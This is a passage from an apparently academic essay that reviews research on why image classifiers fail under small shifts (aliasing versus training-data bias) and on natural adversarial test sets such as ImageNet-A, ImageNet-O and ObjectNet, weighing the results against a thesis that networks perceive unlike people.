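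In *SmoothShift*, Chen, Ouyang and Wu (2026) found the periodic pattern in crafted attacks on three vision-language models, including Qwen3.5-4B. Most small cyclic shifts made the attacks much weaker, but shifts of exactly one or two patch widths weakened them little. In one example with LLaVA-1.5, whose patches are 14 pixels wide, a shift of three pixels restored the correct answer, but a shift of 14 did not.

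### What sampling theory leaves open

Chen and colleagues found that accuracy on unaltered pictures stayed fairly stable whatever the shift. Many answers can change without affecting accuracy, but the result still illustrates a limit of sampling theory. The theory shows that a shift can change the numbers inside a network, but not how likely the change is to be large enough to alter the label. That likelihood depends on how close the picture was to the boundary between two labels.

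The probability that a one-pixel shift changes the label varies widely between pictures, even within a single network. Azulay and Weiss measured how closely each test picture resembled its nearest neighbours in the training set. For the pictures with the closest resemblance, a one-pixel shift almost never changed the label, while for those with the least, it did so nearly 30% of the time. The strides were the same in both cases, so although aliasing makes these failures possible, whether they occur depends largely on what the network has learned.

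Comparisons between networks support this. Gruver and colleagues tested 410 classifiers and found that the more accurate ones were less sensitive to small shifts. Convolutional networks were no less sensitive than transformers of similar accuracy, even though transformers split images into coarse patches. Better training and larger models reduced this sensitivity at least as much as blurring did.

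A stride can even make a network less sensitive to shifts. Some networks have no global sum at the end and give every position in the final map its own weight, so any movement of the map affects the answer. A total stride of eight reduces an eight-pixel movement of the picture to one step in the final map. *Stride and Translation Invariance in CNNs* reports the effect for CIFAR-10 pictures moved by up to ten pixels. With 5 by 5 pooling windows, raising the total stride from one to eight increased the similarity between the outputs for the original and moved pictures from 0.62 to 0.79, where 1 is a perfect match. With 2 by 2 windows, which smooth the map less, the similarity fell slightly, from 0.63 to 0.61.

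When aliasing causes an error, the network may have detected the right features and then lost some of them before producing its answer. Such an error resembles the incidental limits that Firestone distinguishes from a lack of knowledge, so it is weaker evidence for the unlike-perception thesis. The comparison is imperfect because strides are part of the network's processing at many stages, not just a restriction on its input or output.

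The theory covers rotation less well than shifts. A filter that responds to vertical edges ignores horizontal ones, so turning a picture changes the sum of its responses even at a stride of one. Sampling can add to the problem. *Using and Abusing Equivariance* (2023) shows that a stride can break the exact handling of quarter turns in networks designed for it. If a layer pools a 5-by-5 map in 2-by-2 windows with a stride of two, it leaves out the bottom row and the right-hand column. After a clockwise quarter turn, it leaves out what used to be the top row and the right-hand column.

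Gruver and colleagues conclude that aliasing is the main cause of errors under rotation and rescaling as well as shifts, because in a ResNet-50 each layer's share of the error was almost the same for all three. But their measure covers only infinitesimally small transformations. Their conclusion may well hold for a slight tilt or a one-pixel enlargement, but a 30-degree rotation also changes which filters respond, and a bus seen from below has features that were rare in the training images.

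Sampling theory explains even less about why a network misclassifies unaltered photographs. Fine detail in such a photograph may alias, but the theorems concern how a picture relates to a moved copy of itself, so a network could satisfy them perfectly and still give the same wrong label in every position.

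## Experiments that change the network or its training

Aliasing and the narrow range of training photographs are rival explanations of shift failures, and trying to fix either one also tests whether it is the cause. If aliasing is the cause, a network without it should never change its label when the picture moves. Failures caused by the training photographs should instead occur mostly on unusual pictures, and more varied training should reduce them.

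Zhang tried both kinds of remedy on the same network. He trained a VGG network on CIFAR-10 with and without shifted copies of the training pictures, and with and without a blur before each stride. He then gave the network two randomly shifted copies of each test picture and measured how often the labels differed:

| Training | No blur | Blur seven positions wide |
|---|---|---|
| Without shifted pictures | 11.9% | 1.9% |
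| With shifted pictures | 3.4% | 1.2% |

The blur and the training on shifted pictures each remove most of the disagreements on their own, and the blur removes more. The blur also raised accuracy from 91.6% to 93.0% in the network trained without shifted pictures, but it made almost no difference in the network trained with them (93.4% against 93.2%).

These were 32-pixel pictures under cyclic shifts, which is an easy case. On ImageNet the same blur helped much less.

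### Blurring before each stride

Zhang tested three blurs of increasing strength on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They raised its consistency, the percentage of image pairs given the same label, by 0.8, 1.7 and 2.1 points. Accuracy also rose by 0.7 to 0.9 points, which surprised him because a blur discards information. For comparison, doubling the number of layers raised consistency by 0.6 points and accuracy by 1.2.

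The gain in accuracy seems to come from removing aliasing and not from a side effect of the blur. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that a blur also smooths the signals that adjust the network during training and can widen the area that each filter covers. As a control, they added blurs where, in theory, none are needed, and accuracy fell. It rose when they added blurs where the network can't learn to blur for itself. They measured accuracy, though, and not the rate of label changes.

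Azulay and Weiss then ran their one-pixel tests on three of Zhang's blurred networks. When the test images were small photographs in a black frame, the label still changed about 15% of the time. With ordinary crops, the blurred networks were stable on pictures that resembled the training set, but on the least typical pictures the rate reached 20%, compared with about 30% for the unblurred networks.

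These networks still had a lot of aliasing, so aliasing may explain more than a third of the failures. Zhang had left the first strided convolution of the ResNets unblurred because blurring there would have required too much computation. The nonlinearities after each blur also create new fine detail, as Azulay and Weiss had shown with their worked example.

Hossain, Teng and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-aliasing Deep Image Classifiers using Novel Depth Adaptive Blurring and Activation Function*, tried to deal with the nonlinearities as well. They found that deeper layers contain more fine detail, so they let the network learn its own blurs, with the constraint that each must be stronger than the one before. They also replaced the ReLU with a function that levels off for large inputs:

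F(x) = 0, if x is zero or less

F(x) = x, if x is between 0 and α

F(x) = α sin(ln(x/α)) + α, if x is between α and about 4.8α

F(x) = 2α, if x is larger still

The network learns the value of α. The function limits how far one strong response can stand out from its neighbours. Hossain and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on several kinds of shift. The function still has a sharp corner at zero, so it reduces the new frequencies without putting an upper limit on them.

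### Taking the strides out

A network without strides has no aliasing from sampling. Azulay and Weiss trained two small AlexNet-style networks on CIFAR-10, one with strides and one without, and both labelled about 80% of the pictures correctly. They tested both on shrunken pictures in a black frame, at sizes not used in training. The stride-free network never changed its label when the picture moved.

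Both networks learned from the same narrow set of photographs, and the test pictures were unusual for both, but only the network with strides failed. Narrow training alone is therefore not enough to produce the failures. Azulay and Weiss do not think removing strides is feasible for large pictures, because it would take too much computation.

A network without strides is invariant to shifts only if its last layers also ignore position. VGG-16 ends in layers that give every position its own weight. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues replaced these with averages over all positions, taken at several depths, and tested the result on 160 ImageNet categories with shifts of up to 50 pixels. Shifting the images lowered accuracy by an average of 9 points in the original network and 5 in the modified one. Some of the original VGG-16's loss therefore came from its last layers rather than from sampling.

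### Choosing the grid from the picture

Chaman and Dokmanić (2020), in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, kept the strides but changed which values the layers discard. A layer with a stride of two can keep any of four grids of positions, and an ordinary layer always keeps the same one. When the picture moves by one pixel, the values on one grid move to another, so the four sets of values stay the same apart from their order and a possible displacement. The layer can therefore calculate the sum of squares for each set and keep the set with the largest sum, whichever grid it is on.

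In Zhang's max-pooling example, an ordinary stride keeps either 0, 1, 0, 1 or 1, 1, 1, 1, depending on the shift. An adaptive layer keeps the set with the larger sum of squares. The sums are 2 and 4, so it keeps 1, 1, 1, 1 in both cases. Later layers therefore receive identical numbers, and there is no difference for a ReLU to magnify.

Chaman and Dokmanić trained an ordinary ResNet-18 on ImageNet without any shifted pictures. Random cyclic shifts of up to 32 pixels changed its label 19.6% of the time. The widest blur they tried reduced that rate to 12.1%. Adaptive sampling reduced it to zero and raised accuracy from 64.9% to 67.1%. When they combined adaptive sampling with the widest blur, the label changed for a few pictures because two grids had exactly equal sums.

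With adaptive sampling, the layer still samples fine detail too coarsely and distorts it (aliasing), but the distortion is now the same wherever the picture is. This refines the sampling explanation by attributing label changes under whole-pixel shifts to distortion that varies with position. A network can still recognise pictures well when the distortion is constant.

After a half-pixel shift, however, all four sets contain new values, and the guarantee no longer applies.

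### Networks without aliasing

The alias-free convolutional network AFC also handles shifts by fractions of a pixel. Michaeli and colleagues built it from ConvNeXt-Tiny by replacing one component at a time, which shows roughly how much each source of aliasing contributes. The original network changed its label after 5.2% of random whole-pixel shifts and 8.0% of half-pixel shifts. With polynomial activations, ideal blurs and a new normalisation step, both rates fell to 3.0%. Computing the activations on a finer grid then brought both to zero.

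More than half of the whole-pixel failures therefore remained until the last change, which dealt with the nonlinearities. Adding the components in another order might change the exact split, but the result helps explain why Zhang's blurs helped so little on ImageNet.

The finished network, AFC, was 1.1 percentage points less accurate than the original ConvNeXt. Michaeli and colleagues attribute most of the loss to the normalisation step. ConvNeXt rescales each position separately, which acts as an extra nonlinearity, whereas AFC rescales the entire layer by one number.

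*Alias-Free ViT* (October 2025) applies the same ideas to XCiT, a vision transformer that compares features instead of tokens. For each pair of features, XCiT multiplies their values at every position and adds up the products. This sum doesn't change when both features move together. The remaining changes are to blur before each stride and compute the activations on a finer grid. Polynomial activations lowered accuracy too much, so the network keeps ordinary ones and is only almost invariant to shifts.

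The table compares these designs with adaptive sampling, under random cyclic shifts on ImageNet:

| Network | Accuracy | Label changed, whole-pixel shift | Label changed, half-pixel shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 82.1% | 5.2% | 8.0% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny, adaptive sampling | 82.1% | 0.002% | 6.8% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny, alias-free (AFC) | 81.0% | 0% | 0% |
| XCiT-Nano | 70.4% | 16.3% | 18.0% |
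| XCiT-Nano, adaptive sampling | 68.4% | 0% | 12.5% |
| XCiT-Nano, alias-free | 70.5% | 0.8% | 1.3% |
| XCiT-Small | 82.0% | 8.6% | 10.2% |
| XCiT-Small, adaptive sampling | 81.3% | 0% | 6.0% |
| XCiT-Small, alias-free | 81.8% | 0.5% | 0.6% |

Adaptive sampling leaves most of the half-pixel failures, while the alias-free designs remove nearly all of them, even at the worst shift for each picture. The alias-free XCiT-Nano labelled 69.9% of the pictures correctly under every whole-pixel shift tested, compared with 50.9% for the original.

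Alias-free networks require more computation. AFC took 418 hours to train, compared with 84 for the original, and takes more than six times as long to label a picture. The alias-free version of XCiT-Small took about seven times longer to train.

### Photographs that resemble the training set

The other explanation starts from how people take photographs. Azulay and Weiss marked the eyes by hand in ImageNet's pictures of Tibetan terriers and measured their positions and the distance between them. Almost every picture was a close-up with the dog's face in the centre. They also tested all the ImageNet categories and found that the positions and sizes of objects were strongly biased, which they call the photographer's bias.

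Random cropping during training changes a terrier's position in the image, but only within a narrow range, so a network may never learn to ignore shifts of a small terrier in the corner of a garden.

To test this, Azulay and Weiss measured how typical each test picture was of the training pictures. They correlated the list of numbers that ResNet-50 computes for it just before choosing a label with the lists for all the training pictures, then averaged the correlations for the ten most similar. Across 1,000 randomly chosen test pictures, all cropped at the centre, the rate of label changes rose from near zero to nearly 30% as typicality fell. The curve was almost the same for three different networks, as expected if the cause lay in the photographs they had all been trained on.

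Near-ties between labels may explain part of this curve, since networks tend to be less confident about atypical pictures. Two further results suggest that near-ties don't explain all of it. The average change in the score also rose as typicality fell, and near-ties alone would not produce large changes in score. Azulay and Weiss also found that one network's confidence predicted how often the other networks would change their labels, but this relation seemed weaker than the one with typicality.

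The measure comes from inside a network, so a picture may score as atypical because ResNet-50 represents it badly, even if a person would call it an ordinary photograph. The correlation also can't establish that unusual framing causes the instability.

Shrinking a photograph inside a frame comes closer to an experiment because it makes the same picture less typical, and it roughly tripled the rate of label changes. But shrinking also squeezes the same detail into fewer pixels and makes a one-pixel shift larger relative to the object, so aliasing should also raise the rate. Separating the two explanations requires changing the training while keeping the test pictures the same.

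### What networks learned from altered training pictures

Azulay and Weiss trained three copies of ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, one on the unaltered pictures, one on pictures shrunk and placed at random on a black background, and one on pictures enlarged and cropped at random. Each kind of training reduced label changes mainly for test pictures of the sizes used in that training, so the networks did not learn a general rule that position is irrelevant. The improvement from training on small pictures also suggests that aliasing in those pictures is not the only cause of the label changes, since such training should otherwise have made little difference.

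Chaman and Dokmanić found the same limit by turning the CIFAR-10 test pictures upside down, which none of their networks had met in training. The table shows how often a random cyclic shift of up to three pixels changed the label given by a ResNet-18:

| Remedy | Upright pictures | Upside-down pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Training on shifted pictures | 2.2% | 15.1% |
| Blur five positions wide | 1.8% | 10.8% |
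| Adaptive sampling | 0% | 0% |

On upright images, all three remedies looked nearly equivalent. When the images were turned upside down, the network trained on shifted images lost most of its stability, and so did the network with blurring. The stability of a network with blurring evidently still depends on what it has learned, because its weights and thresholds determine whether the differences that remain after blurring affect its output. Erasing square patches from the images similarly reduced stability, and larger patches reduced it more.

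Michaeli and colleagues saw this on ImageNet pictures degraded by noise, blur, fog and similar effects. Networks without their guarantee lost correct answers under the worst shift by a fraction of a pixel, and the loss rose from about 5% to as much as 23% at the most severe degradation. AFC lost no correct answers to shifts at any level of degradation, although its accuracy fell as the degradation increased.

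Training on altered images is still the easiest remedy for the photographs people usually take, as Zhang's CIFAR-10 figures show, but it does not seem to prevent every error. Even after Engstrom and colleagues used worst-of-ten training on ImageNet, some rotations and shifts still fooled the network.

### Cameras, borders and new scenery

All the guarantees so far hold for cyclic shifts, and the networks that have them begin to fail again under realistic shifts. Chaman and Dokmanić measured this on CIFAR-10 by padding the pictures with zeros and cropping them at random. An ordinary ResNet-18 changed its label 9.2% of the time. Adaptive sampling reduced the rate to 4.9%, as did a blur five positions wide without adaptive sampling. Chaman and Dokmanić explain that small differences at the border grow and spread inwards from layer to layer, so a network can lose its invariance even if it has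 no strides.

Shifman and Weiss proposed a remedy for realistic shifts, crop selection, which leaves the network as it is. It works as follows:

1. A simple filter gives a score to every possible crop of a fixed size within the picture.
2. The program picks the crop with the highest score, provided that it also beats its eight neighbours.
3. The network receives only this crop.

If the picture shifts slightly, the filter usually selects the same part of the scene, so the network receives exactly the same pixels. The filter doesn't have to find the object. One version gives higher scores to crops with a bright region surrounded by a darker one. Another uses random weights and works about equally well.

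Shifman and Weiss also proved a limit on how often the choice can change. For a picture n pixels wide, crops k pixels wide and shifts of up to Δ pixels:

chance that some shift changes the output ≤ 1 − ((n − k + 1 − 2Δ) / (n − k + 1 + 2Δ))²

The fraction compares the crops present in every shifted version with those that appear in at least one. If the highest-scoring crop is present in every version, it still scores highest after any of the shifts. The proof assumes that this crop is equally likely to be anywhere in the picture. For a 256-pixel picture, a 150-pixel crop and a one-pixel shift, the limit is about 7%. Smaller crops make the output more stable, but they remove more of the scene and lower accuracy.

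The next table gives the rates of label change under realistic shifts. The crop-selection rows are for the filter that looks for bright regions.

| Network | Accuracy | Random, size 1 | Worst, size 1 | Random, size 9 | Worst, size 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 78.3% | 3.9% | 10.2% | 7.2% | 24.8% |
| AFC | 74.9% | 1.0% | 2.7% | 3.4% | 12.3% |
| ConvNeXt-T, crop selection | 72.9% | 0.8% | 2.1% | 4.8% | 17.1% |
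| DINOv2 | 84.1% | 2.4% | 6.6% | 4.1% | 15.8% |
| DINOv2, crop selection | 82.4% | 0.5% | 1.2% | 2.8% | 10.6% |

Shifman and Weiss describe the loss of accuracy from crop selection as negligible. That is fair for DINOv2, which lost 1.7 points, but ConvNeXt-T lost more than five. Under cyclic shifts, the program can also consider crops that wrap around the edges, so it always chooses the same crop. This made DINOv2 perfectly stable, with an accuracy of 83.9%. The method handles only whole-pixel shifts.

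Ercan's phase marginalization, which averages outputs over four positions of the patch grid, also leaves the network unchanged. On Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, it raised the score for labelling every pixel from 52.9 to 53.5 out of 100, but took about four times as long per picture. Averaging four runs with ordinary small shifts reached 53.2, so about half of the gain comes from averaging of any kind. Sixteen grid positions did hardly better than four. The grid's position evidently accounts for few of the errors in this task.

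### How much each cause explains

Under cyclic shifts, every failure involves aliasing. Networks without aliasing do not change their labels, whether the image is typical or unusual and whether or not they were trained on shifted images. An ordinary network with all its strides is also nearly stable on typical photographs. A failure normally requires both sampling that makes the signal depend on position and an image for which the network has not learned to compensate. Removing either cause prevents most failures, so each can seem to explain almost all of them, and assigning a percentage to each is meaningless.

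Comparing AFC with ConvNeXt-T gives a rough estimate of how many label changes remain under realistic shifts once aliasing is removed. AFC changed its label about a quarter as often as ConvNeXt-T for one-pixel shifts, and about half as often for nine-pixel shifts. This may understate the effect of removing aliasing, since AFC was less accurate and less accurate networks usually change their labels more. The remaining changes must come from scenery that enters or leaves the picture, and from the way the network treats the borders. At nine pixels, the change in scenery is a real difference between the pictures, so some of the label changes may be reasonable.

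When Alabau-Bosque and colleagues tested larger rotations, of up to 20 degrees, all their networks steadily lost accuracy, including those that were more robust to shifts.

These results suggest that errors under small shifts come mostly from an incidental limit, which the second premise of the argument for the unlike-perception thesis rules out. AFC recognises objects almost as well as the original network without any aliasing, so a network does not need aliasing to recognise them. Crop selection removes most of DINOv2's failures under one-pixel shifts without changing its weights, using a filter that does not itself recognise objects.

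Crop selection only hides the problem, since DINOv2 would still give different answers to two neighbouring crops if it received both, and a person would not. The retrained networks are therefore better evidence against the thesis. Some doubt remains because a network trained without aliasing may have learned different features from the original, and neither team compared them.

The remedies don't make networks see like people either. A network with adaptive sampling is perfectly stable even before training, when it can't recognise anything. After training, it was still perfectly stable on upside-down pictures but got more than half of them wrong. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues do claim a closer match to human vision. They used their modified network to measure how different two pictures look, and compared the results with people's judgements of pictures shifted by increasing amounts. The correlation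 rose from 0.83 to 0.95, but the average distance from the human curves stayed at 0.027. The test also covered only how large a change looks, not what people recognise in the picture.

The role of typicality gives the thesis more support. A network whose predictions are stable for large, central terriers but not for small ones has learned something narrower than "terrier", and changing the sampling won't broaden it. People would presumably do better with the small terriers, but they have seen dogs at many distances all their lives, while the network has been trained mostly on close-ups. The difference may therefore come from experience, and people and the network could still share the same kind of visual processing.

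## Collections of unaltered photographs that classifiers get wrong

Networks also mislabel unaltered photographs, but the standard test sets are a poor source of such errors for researchers to study. ImageNet's test pictures tend to be simple close-ups, and ordinary classifiers usually label at least 90% of them correctly in the 200 categories that Hendrycks and colleagues chose. The team therefore searched a much larger supply of photographs for those that a ResNet-50 got wrong. The resulting test set, ImageNet-A, contains 7,500 photographs.

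### Filtering photographs with a ResNet-50

The team first removed categories in which an error would mean little. Besides near-identical breeds of dog, it left out rare animals, objects whose look had changed since 2012, such as the iPod, and things that often form the backdrop of a picture, such as valleys. It then downloaded photographs that users of the wildlife site iNaturalist and the photo site Flickr had labelled or tagged, and added others from the search engine DuckDuckGo. The dragonflies, which the team reduced from 81,413 photographs to 80, show how the selection worked:

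1. Two ResNet-50s labelled ten crops of each photograph. The team deleted the photograph if a network labelled any crop correctly, or if either network gave the correct label a score above 15%. This left 8,925.
2. A program allowed each kind of confusion, such as a Persian cat labelled as a lynx, to appear at most 15 times. This left 1,452.
3. People picked the final 80, choosing photographs that were clear and showed only one of the categories.

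Filtering with ResNet-50s removed 89% of the dragonfly photographs, and the final 80 are about 0.1% of the originals. Accuracy on ImageNet-A therefore does not estimate how often a classifier fails on dragonflies.

The team deleted any photograph that the network classified correctly in at least one of ten crops. This rule would probably have removed a photograph that the network got wrong only because of the object's position in the frame, so the remaining errors differ from those caused by small shifts.

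The 15% limit on the correct label's score also removed many pictures where that label scored almost as high as the wrong one. But the wrong label did not need a high score, so ImageNet-A can include pictures that a network misclassified with little confidence in any label.

The photographs in ImageNet-A also differ as a group from those the networks were trained on. Hendrycks and colleagues found that, on a standard measure of the distance between two image collections, ImageNet's validation and test sets are about 1 apart, while ImageNet-A is about 50 from each.

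### Confident labels for unfamiliar things

Hendrycks and colleagues built a second set, ImageNet-O, to test whether low confidence scores can flag pictures of things that are not on a classifier's list of labels.

ImageNet-O contains 2,000 pictures from ImageNet-22K, a much larger version of ImageNet, that belong to none of the standard 1,000 categories. For example, the standard categories include triceratops, and ImageNet-O contains pictures of *Tyrannosaurus rex*. The pictures were chosen by hand for clarity from those to which a ResNet-50 gave a standard label with high confidence, so the dataset does select for confident errors.

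The test mixes these 2,000 pictures with ordinary ones from 200 standard categories and ranks them all by the network's confidence, lowest first. A ranking that puts every unfamiliar picture first scores 100%, and a random ranking scores 16.7%, the share of unfamiliar pictures in the mixture. ResNet-50 scored 16.2%, DenseNet-121 16.1% and the vision transformer DeiT-base 24.8%, so the confidence score was almost useless for detecting these unfamiliar pictures.

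A wrong label in ImageNet-O is weak evidence that classifiers perceive images differently from people, because the classifier had no correct label to choose. A person limited to the same list might also call a *Tyrannosaurus* a triceratops. The classifier's high confidence is stronger evidence, since a person could add that the label fits badly. But ImageNet-O includes only pictures that a ResNet-50 labelled with high confidence, so it can't be used to estimate how often a ResNet-50 is confident about unfamiliar things.

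### Networks that took no part in the filtering

The errors might have been peculiar to the two ResNet-50s in the filter. In that case other networks should have done almost as well on ImageNet-A as on ordinary pictures of the same categories. These are the results for networks that learned only from the standard ImageNet training set:

| Network | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.8% |
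| DenseNet-121 | 2.2% |
| ResNet-50, newly trained | 2.2% |
| VGG16 | 2.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 6.1% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 10.2% |
| Res2Net-152 | 22.4% |
| DeiT-base | 28.2% |

Guessing at random among 200 categories would give 0.5% accuracy. The errors transfer even to DeiT-base, which does not use convolutions to combine information across the picture. Hendrycks and colleagues contrast this with pixel attacks, most of which transfer only between networks of the same family. They note that when researchers filtered language tests in a similar way, the errors did not reliably transfer even to weaker models.

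The networks in the table had one thing in common besides their task, which was their training pictures. Hendrycks and colleagues tried several ways of changing the training, using a ResNet-50 each time:

| Change in training | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|
| None | 2.2% |
| Training against pixel attacks | 1.7% |
| Pictures repainted in the style of artworks | 2.3% |
| Pieces of one picture pasted into another (CutMix) | 7.3% |
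| Earlier training on photographs of places | 1.6% |
| Earlier training on ImageNet-21K (14 million pictures) | 11.4% |

After the network was also trained on 80% of ImageNet-A, its accuracy on the remaining 20% stayed below 2%. The photographs therefore do not share a simple feature that a network can learn from a few thousand examples.

Changes to the architecture helped more. Replacing the building blocks of a ResNet-50 with a newer type, Res2Net, raised accuracy to 14.6% without any additional pictures. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that better architectures were a more promising route than more data. That was reasonable given an experiment with about ten times as many pictures as the standard ImageNet set, but later networks trained on more than a thousand times as many, with very different results.

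### Background, colour and texture

Hendrycks and colleagues looked through tens of thousands of candidate photographs and described several patterns in the errors. Some labels seemed to rest on a single visual feature. For example, the networks labelled thin radiating lines as a harvestman, a long-legged relative of spiders, and tricycles as bicycles. Other labels seemed to depend on colour or texture. One network confidently mislabelled a picture as "banana", but labelled it correctly after the team altered the colours.

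A third group of errors seemed to come from the objects' surroundings. Networks learn to match a whole picture to a label, so they can come to associate the label with anything that often appears beside the object. The team found that the networks associated snow with shovels, hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds, and leafy branches with capuchin monkeys.

These patterns are plausible, but they come from inspecting pictures that the networks had already got wrong. Testing an explanation requires changing the suspected cause and checking whether the network's label changes. Li, Li and colleagues (2021) tested the role of the background this way in *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*.

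Researchers noticed that objects in ImageNet-A are often small, surrounded by clutter or in unusual places, such as a stingray on a shore. They took 100 of the photographs at random and used a program to mark the regions that contributed most to the answers of a ResNeXt-50 network. The network labelled only 6% of the photographs correctly. In about 70% of the wrong cases, these regions did not overlap the object. For a lynx on a wooden bridge, for example, the network relied on the bridge and answered "park bench" with 73% confidence.

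### Finding the object first

Li and colleagues then combined several classifiers with Faster R-CNN, an object detector. The detector proposes regions that may contain an object and labels each one, and the label with the highest confidence counts as the answer for the whole picture. In a separate experiment, ten volunteers drew a box around the object in each photograph, and the researchers gave the classifiers only the contents of the box.

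| Network | Whole picture | With the detector | Cropped by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.0% | 10.2% | 25.2% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 5.9% | 22.3% | 34.8% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 38.1% | 45.7% | 49.3% |
| EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp | 44.7% | 54.0% | 59.6% |

AdvProp, a training method that adds pixel attacks to the training set as extra examples, raised EfficientNet-B7's accuracy on whole pictures by almost seven points. Hendrycks and colleagues had tested a simpler form of training on pixel attacks, but it slightly lowered accuracy.

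Both methods of finding the object improved every network's accuracy. But a cropped object fills more of the network's input, so the gain could come from its larger size rather than the missing background. Detectors also enlarge the regions they propose. To separate the two effects, Li and colleagues sorted the cropped objects into groups by size and gave each group to the ResNet-50 at close to its original scale. The network labelled 16.9% correctly, compared with 25.2% when they enlarged every object to the usual input size. By this estimate, removing the background accounts for about two thirds of the gain and enlarging the object for the rest.

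This ResNet-50 scored exactly zero on the whole pictures because it had been used to filter them, so almost any change to the pictures would have raised its score. The newly trained ResNet-50 scored 2.2% on the unchanged pictures, which suggests roughly how large this effect is. Most of the rise to 16.9% must therefore have another cause.

Background still explains only part of the errors. In 29% of the photographs, the object already spanned more than half of the picture's width or height, so cropping could remove little. The ResNet-50 labelled only 11.9% of these correctly after cropping. Another 868 objects spanned between a sixteenth and an eighth of the picture. The network labelled 7.6% of them correctly without enlargement and 27.5% when the input was doubled in width and height. Li and colleagues remark that people cannot recognise many of these tiny objects either.

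Some of these errors are weaker evidence for the unlike-perception thesis than others. When a photograph is shrunk until a fox covers only a few pixels, the network's input lacks the detail it needs, which is an incidental limit. A picture with several objects creates another, because a network may correctly name a chair when the official label is "lynx". Li and colleagues found examples of this. A ResNeXt-50 also labelled a stingray "volcano" with 88% confidence, which is harder to explain by such limits because the picture contained no volcano.

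These networks do better when someone else has picked out the object from its background, whereas people normally find it themselves by moving their eyes around the scene. An inability to select the object would be a real difference from human vision, but only in one component, and adding a detector partly made up for it.

### How well people do on the filtered photographs

The estimate of about 90% human accuracy on ImageNet-A is for the graduate students who built the set over several months. They had memorised the categories and kept only photographs in which they judged the object to be clear, so other people's accuracy could be considerably lower.

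Li and colleagues prepared a new test set, ImageNet-A-Plus, by removing photographs with extremely small objects and cropping the others so that the object filled about as much of the picture as is usual in ImageNet. They also removed every photograph whose cropped object a ResNet-50 could recognise, which left 3,286 pictures.

Four adults studied 600 ordinary ImageNet photographs, three from each of the 200 categories. To continue, they had to label at least 90% of another 200 ordinary photographs correctly, and two of the four failed. The other two then labelled 600 pictures from ImageNet-A-Plus and got 79.5% and 76.7% right. They could look up the training examples during the test but rarely did.

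The two people did far better than the best network, EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp, which scored 49.6% on the full set. They were still far from perfect, even though the objects were larger than in the original photographs. At least one of them was right on 92% of the pictures, which suggests that most of the objects were recognisable but that any single viewer misses many of them. The networks also did worse on the pictures that one or both people got wrong.

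Two people are too few for a precise estimate, and the second filter made the photographs harder for networks and perhaps for people too. Still, the result supports Buckner's warning about judging machines against an overestimate of human competence. Even after training, half of the volunteers could not reach 90% on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

Some of the remaining errors reflect problems with the photographs or their labels rather than mistakes by the classifiers. While cropping ImageNet-A, the volunteers found pictures with wrong labels, such as an "ambulance" photograph without an ambulance, pictures that contained two of the 200 categories, and objects that they could not recognise even when they knew the label. Li and colleagues removed 127 photographs, or 1.7% of the set, for these reasons.

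### ObjectNet, a set without a filter

Controlling how people take the photographs can also make a test set difficult. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid 5,982 people to photograph objects in their own homes. A phone app randomly chose one of four kinds of room, one of three camera angles and one of 50 rotations, and an animation showed how to turn the object. The team kept 50,000 of the 95,824 photographs it collected. These cover 313 categories, 113 of which are also in ImageNet.

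These pictures are easy in some ways, because the object is usually near the centre and little or nothing hides it. But the random instructions produced chairs lying on their backs and other scenes that are rare in photographs people choose to share.

Barbu and colleagues did not use any network's errors to choose the photographs, with one partial exception. Many workers who did not have an object photographed a picture of it on a screen, and the researchers deleted these photographs because networks tend to classify them very easily. The people who checked the remaining pictures were told not to remove one merely because it was hard to recognise.

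Six networks trained on ImageNet, from AlexNet in 2012 to PNASNet-5L in 2018, scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet pictures of the same categories. ResNet-152, for example, labelled 29% of the ObjectNet pictures correctly. Newer networks did better on both sets, but the gap stayed about the same.

Barbu and colleagues attribute the drop to the controls. For each category they ranked rooms, camera angles and rotations by how well ResNet-152 did, then averaged over categories. The gap between best and worst was about 15 points for rooms, 15 for camera angles and 20 for rotations.

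These gaps overstate the effects, because ranking small groups by their results produces a gap even when the groups do not really differ. A category has about 160 photographs, or about 40 for each kind of room, so chance alone would produce a gap of roughly 10 to 15 points between the best and worst rooms. The effect of rotation is more credible, given how strongly strange poses affected networks in Alcorn and colleagues' tests, but the 50 rotation groups are even smaller. The breakdown therefore does not show how much each control contributed to the drop.

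Another test supports the idea that ObjectNet is hard because its pictures are varied. On 11 other collections, training on eight pictures per category typically raises accuracy by about 37 points. On ObjectNet, retraining the last layer of ResNet-152 on eight pictures per category raised accuracy only from 29% to 39%, and using 64 raised it to 50%. A few examples were not enough for the network to learn what an object looks like from unfamiliar angles, at least while the earlier layers stayed fixed.

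#### The dispute over scoring

Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, objected that Barbu and colleagues had given whole scenes to classifiers designed to name a single object. He drew a box around the labelled object in each of the 18,574 photographs from the shared categories and tested six networks on the contents. Accuracy was 20 to 30 points higher than in his own tests on whole photographs, and for bananas it rose from 27% to 70%.

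Borji did not have Barbu and colleagues' code, and his results on whole pictures were lower than theirs. Compared with their published results, using the boxes raised accuracy by only about 10 to 15 points. Adding the most favourable gain, 30 points, to their best result still leaves a gap of at least 15 points to ImageNet. Borji therefore agrees that the networks do badly on ObjectNet but disagrees about the size of the drop.

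His objection resembles the one about clutter in ImageNet-A. It is strong when the picture contains several nameable objects, because the official label is then only one of several correct answers, but weaker when the network names something that is not in the picture. Borji also points out that people use the surroundings to recognise objects, so cropping to a box removes helpful information along with distractions.

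He also found wrong labels and objects that people could hardly recognise, including a tennis racket, a shovel and a container that could be identified as pet food only by reading its label. Barbu and colleagues report a preliminary accuracy of about 95% across seven people, but those people said which objects were present in the scene, which is easier than giving the one label scored as correct.

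#### Worst case and average case

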